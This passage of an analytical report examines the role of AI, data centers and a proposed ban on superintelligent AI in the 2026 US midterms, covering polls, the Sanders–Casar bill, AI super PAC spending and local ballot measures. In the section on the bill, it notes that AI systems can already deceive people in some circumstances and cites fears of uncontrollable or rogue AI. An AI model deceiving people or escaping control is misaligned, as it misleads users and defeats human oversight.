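Several journalists credited the data center backlash with helping Democrats win. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says it played a role in key races, and Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, calls hatred of data centers the election's clearest lesson. The University of Massachusetts researchers suggest more cautiously that Republicans' connections with an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses. Their survey is from August, so it can show that the industry was unpopular but not that this changed anyone's vote.

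CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) argues more directly that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most voters who opposed having one in their community backed Democratic candidates. But most opponents would have backed Democrats even if nobody had switched parties. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had voted, all for their own party, 58% of the opponents would have voted Democratic. CBS News also found that Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for those voters, opposition alone was not a strong enough reason to switch.

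A similar problem affects a Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. This is much larger than the party gaps on AI in general, so voters may have seen a clearer difference between the parties on data centers. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters preferred Democrats on nearly everything, so part of the 21 points may reflect a good year for the party.

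Lundry thinks the 2026 election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against. Reason disagrees, at least in its headline. It argues that 3% is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers adds to anger about prices because people expect higher electricity bills. The second argument fits Lundry's view at least as well, since it treats data centers as a cost-of-living issue. Reason also concedes that Republicans were unpopular on almost every issue and that no single issue could explain the Democrats' margins.

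Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this was because candidates in both parties had turned against data centers. If so, the issue changed what politicians promised without changing which of them won. Another possible explanation is that campaigns tried the message mainly where they were already behind.

Accounts of the whole election put AI well down the list of voters' concerns. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the Associated Press survey named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by the president. Voters could choose a Democrat for these reasons, whatever they thought about superintelligent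 AI.

Few of Cygnal's respondents had voted because of AI, but they still expected the people they elected to do something about it. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills.

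## What candidates and campaigns did with the issue

No candidate, party or campaign group appears to have cited the Bryson Gillette survey before the midterms. This is based on a few web searches for the firm's name, one of which included the 58% figure, and they could easily have missed a leaflet, a fundraising email or a remark at a local event.

Campaigns had little time to use the finding. Tech.co reported it on Friday, October 30, four days before Election Day, when campaigns had booked most of their advertising and many people had already voted. If Bryson Gillette released the results earlier in October, campaigns had longer, but the date of that release is unconfirmed. Politicians who wanted to quote a poll also had a stronger one from seven weeks earlier, when Data for Progress found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill.

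The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence of whether politicians cared about superintelligent AI. A few campaigned on it, while others took up more familiar AI issues, such as jobs, electricity bills and data centers.

### Politicians who took up superintelligent AI

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios. He announced the proposal on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. But Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was not up for election in 2026, so voters could not reward or punish him for it at the polls that year.

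In a video posted on September 10, William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee in Michigan's 7th Congressional District, said AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause on both AI models and data center construction. He argued that even a 5% chance of a loose bioweapon, or of a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy, was too high. Common Dreams reports that Lawrence had won the nomination in August partly by appealing to fears about data centers. Because the primary came before the video, its result can't show that warnings about rogue AI win votes.

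In February, Saikat Chakrabarti, who was running for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving, asked on social media why Anthropic had released its Opus 4.6 model if it cared more than other companies about keeping AI under control. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought this might be the first attempt to make governing the most advanced AI a campaign issue, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

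Republican examples are harder to find. Mike Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Common Dreams reports that the bill would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, and the bill would not stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

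*Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, a September 19 article by Wilkins (2026) for the technology site Futurism, gives one explanation for the shortage of examples, which is that neither party was willing to use the public's mistrust of AI companies before the midterms. This isn't true of every politician, since Sanders, Casar and Lawrence had all spoken by then. It may be fair to the party leaderships, but fear of the industry isn't the only possible reason for their reluctance. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues, so a candidate with a limited advertising budget had good reason to talk about prices instead.

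### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill on September 23, almost three weeks after announcing it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

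An individual who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent AI that someone had built.

According to Roll Call, the bill would ban both superintelligent AI and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Most headlines left out the second part. AI systems can already deceive people in some circumstances, so the ban could apply to products on sale in 2026, depending on how the department interpreted deception. Voters who told Bryson Gillette they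 opposed companies building superintelligent AI did not necessarily want to give up their current chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors probably did not intend the deception clause to cover such products.

The sponsors' case combined fear of losing control of AI with distrust of AI companies. In its announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders also argued that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced systems if they admit they are losing control. That argument works only if the admission is accurate and not hype.

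Some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement because, if Chinese companies carried on, the pause could give them the lead without preventing superintelligent AI. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning the technology worldwide and to use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. That answers the objection only if other countries agree or the controls work. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI would escape anyone's control could still prefer a domestic ban, because it would leave fewer developers trying to build it.

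Several people who worked on AI endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Scholz, speaking personally, thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. The endorsements show that some employees at these companies are concerned about superintelligent AI, but not how many.

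Support for doing something about advanced AI was wider than support for this ban. Other groups worried about AI were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded to the week's events by calling for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

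The bill had no number when its sponsors released it, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It had not become law by November 3, and whether it had moved any further is unconfirmed. In practice, it gave candidates a specific proposal to support or attack before the midterms.

### The Trump administration's position

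President Trump took almost the opposite view from Sanders, who wanted to make building superintelligence a crime. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Eight days later, at the U.N. General Assembly, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said, according to Roll Call. He used the word for AI in general, so the remark was not necessarily a promise to build superintelligent AI in the survey's sense.

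Trump's tone softened later in the autumn. He met leading AI executives at the end of September. According to the Washington Examiner, he then announced a task force on October 4 called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. None of this amounted to support for a ban or a pause.

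Mousicos described a federal retreat from AI regulation, which fits the president's speeches better than the government's conduct. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the administration's approach as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration was willing to interfere with particular AI models but opposed a general law setting out in advance what companies could build.

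Mousicos also wrote that "no federal laws around AI have been passed", which is wrong if read literally. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it explicitly covers realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal AI research.

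Neither law restricts how powerful an AI system a company may build. If Mousicos meant that Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, the statement is true. That meaning is the one that matters for the survey, because a law on fake images would not protect a voter worried about losing control of superintelligent AI. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can pass AI rules with support from both parties when the harm is specific and the victims are easy to identify.

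### Alex Bores's primary

The June campaign in New York's 12th Congressional District came closest to testing AI safety with voters. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. According to Transformer, the original bill included mandatory reporting and independent safety testing, but negotiations severely weakened it before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it.

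Bores made AI a large part of the campaign, publishing an eight-point plan for federal AI policy in February, four months before the Democratic primary. The plan would have applied the RAISE Act's original requirements nationwide, opened talks with China and other countries developing AI, and funded preparations for emergencies, including a kill switch in case development turned catastrophic. "I think this is the national message, period," Bores told Transformer.

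When Bores published the plan, about three-quarters of his campaign donations had come from outside New York State, many from wealthy supporters of AI safety. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent far more over the whole primary. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation of AI, had been attacking Bores since November and eventually spent more than $8.1 million. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle, according to Sataua's 2026 Fortune article, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

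Bores lost. Micah Lasher won the nomination, with Bores second.

Before the vote, Transformer predicted that a defeat would make other Democrats more afraid of AI regulation, while a victory could give them a blueprint. The result doesn't support such a clear lesson. Leading the Future defeated an opponent it had singled out, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A Democrat who wanted AI regulation could therefore choose either candidate and decide on other grounds, such as experience or housing policy.

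The spending doesn't settle the question either. Public First's side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future's, but Bores, who was known for AI safety, still lost. The attacks may have lost Bores votes that the spending in his favor could not win back. Estimating that would require polling the same voters before and after the advertisements. A better test of AI safety as an issue would be a close race between two otherwise similar candidates, one of whom opposed regulation.

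### What AI money bought

The AI super PACs spent most of their money before the general election, as they did in the Bores race. Together they spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Bores race was unusually large. On Sataua's figures, the two main networks spent about $23 million for or against Bores, or 29% of that total.

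*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal campaign finance records for The Intercept, gives a slightly lower figure of $21.3 million for the same race. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future, a political network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws like the RAISE Act. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

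Public First also has a group for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that the money not go to elections, Sledge reports. Such a condition has limits, because a donation that covers a nonprofit's other costs frees money from other donors for campaigns.

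The contest between the two networks was partly one between AI companies' own backers, and neither network was simply campaigning against superintelligent AI. A donor to Public First might want better safety testing so that companies can build more powerful systems, a goal that a voter who wanted a permanent ban would reject.

The candidates these groups supported had mixed results in competitive general election races. The table covers seven races. Unless otherwise noted, the money was spent to support the candidate named.

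| Race | Groups favoring light regulation or data centers | Groups favoring stronger regulation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million, Darline Graham (R) | none reported | Annie Andrews (D), 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska Senate | none reported | $274,485, Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574, Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426, Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz, 51.5% to 46.4% |
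| Montana's 1st District | $590,428, Aaron Flint (R) | none reported | Sam Forstag (D), who led 51.5% to 45.7% when Flint conceded |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000, Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D), about 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Colorado's 8th District | none reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama's 2nd District | none reported | $960,000, Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |

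The figures for the first four races come from Sataua, and those for the last three mostly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. White puts the AI money for Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million. The group that spent against Buckhout was the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who favor stronger AI regulation.

Candidates supported by the AI industry lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, but the candidate Leading the Future supported won in Florida. Public First called the election as a whole "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own candidates lost in Florida and Alabama.

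Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The Republican lost in six of the seven races, whichever side of the AI debate had provided the money. Ricketts won the seventh, in Nebraska, where his main opponent was an independent. Democrats did well across the country, so a group that had backed Republicans in close races was going to lose most of them.

White's headline figure of $250 million also requires caution, because it includes money from the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, which he won. White reports that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. That is a poor record for the two industries combined, but much of it concerns crypto.

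Sledge suggests that the AI groups avoided contested races in the autumn because they had realized how unpopular AI was. Some evidence supports this. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which earns their goodwill and raises the donor's success rate. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and might have spent much of it the same way even if voters had liked AI.

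### Jobs, electricity bills and data centers

The AI industry backed Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race and spent more there than on any other close general election race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, turned that support into a slogan, "Data Center Darline", and won the seat by 4.4 points. The nickname linked Graham to buildings that voters could see in their own communities, which are easier to show in an advertisement than an argument about whether humans could control a future machine.

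Politicians in both parties had been raising more familiar concerns about AI, such as power costs and jobs, since early in the year. In February, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would make AI companies pay for the power their data centers use and ban new data centers from connecting to the public grid. The Trump administration was reportedly drafting a voluntary agreement on power costs around the same time. Transformer reports that Representative Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, described AI regulation that month as "our opportunity to make sure that jobs are supported".

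At least one group, the Alliance for a Better Future, tried the opposite message. In Kansas, it bought an advertisement that supported Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, promoted AI, and warned that politicians such as Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost to the Democrat, Adam Hamilton. White jokes that Kansans weren't buying it, but the AI groups spent only $81,000 in that race, too little to judge the advertisement by the result.

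Before proposing to ban superintelligent AI, Senator Sanders introduced a bill with Ocasio-Cortez to stop the building of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* lists the wider concerns about AI behind the bill, including workers, the environment, democracy, warfare and children's education, and a person could support the bill because of any one of them.

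On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data center construction, most of them local, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota.

This is strong evidence that data centers were unpopular in those places, but weak evidence about superintelligent AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Those complaints could apply equally to a data center that had nothing to do with AI. Voters could also reject a nearby data center because of noise, or accept one for its tax revenue, whatever they thought of superintelligent AI.

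Towns are more likely to vote on data centers when a company has proposed one nearby or residents have organized against it, so the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Winning 40 of 41 votes therefore doesn't mean that 98% of American communities would vote the same way.

Some voters probably used the measures on data center construction to object to AI itself, since they couldn't vote on superintelligent AI directly. But a yes-or-no vote on construction didn't let them ask for safer AI instead, and in the AI Policy Institute's survey, more voters chose to allow a local data center with guardrails than to ban it. Those guardrails included protections for workers and against extreme risks, which a town can't guarantee by refusing a building permit.
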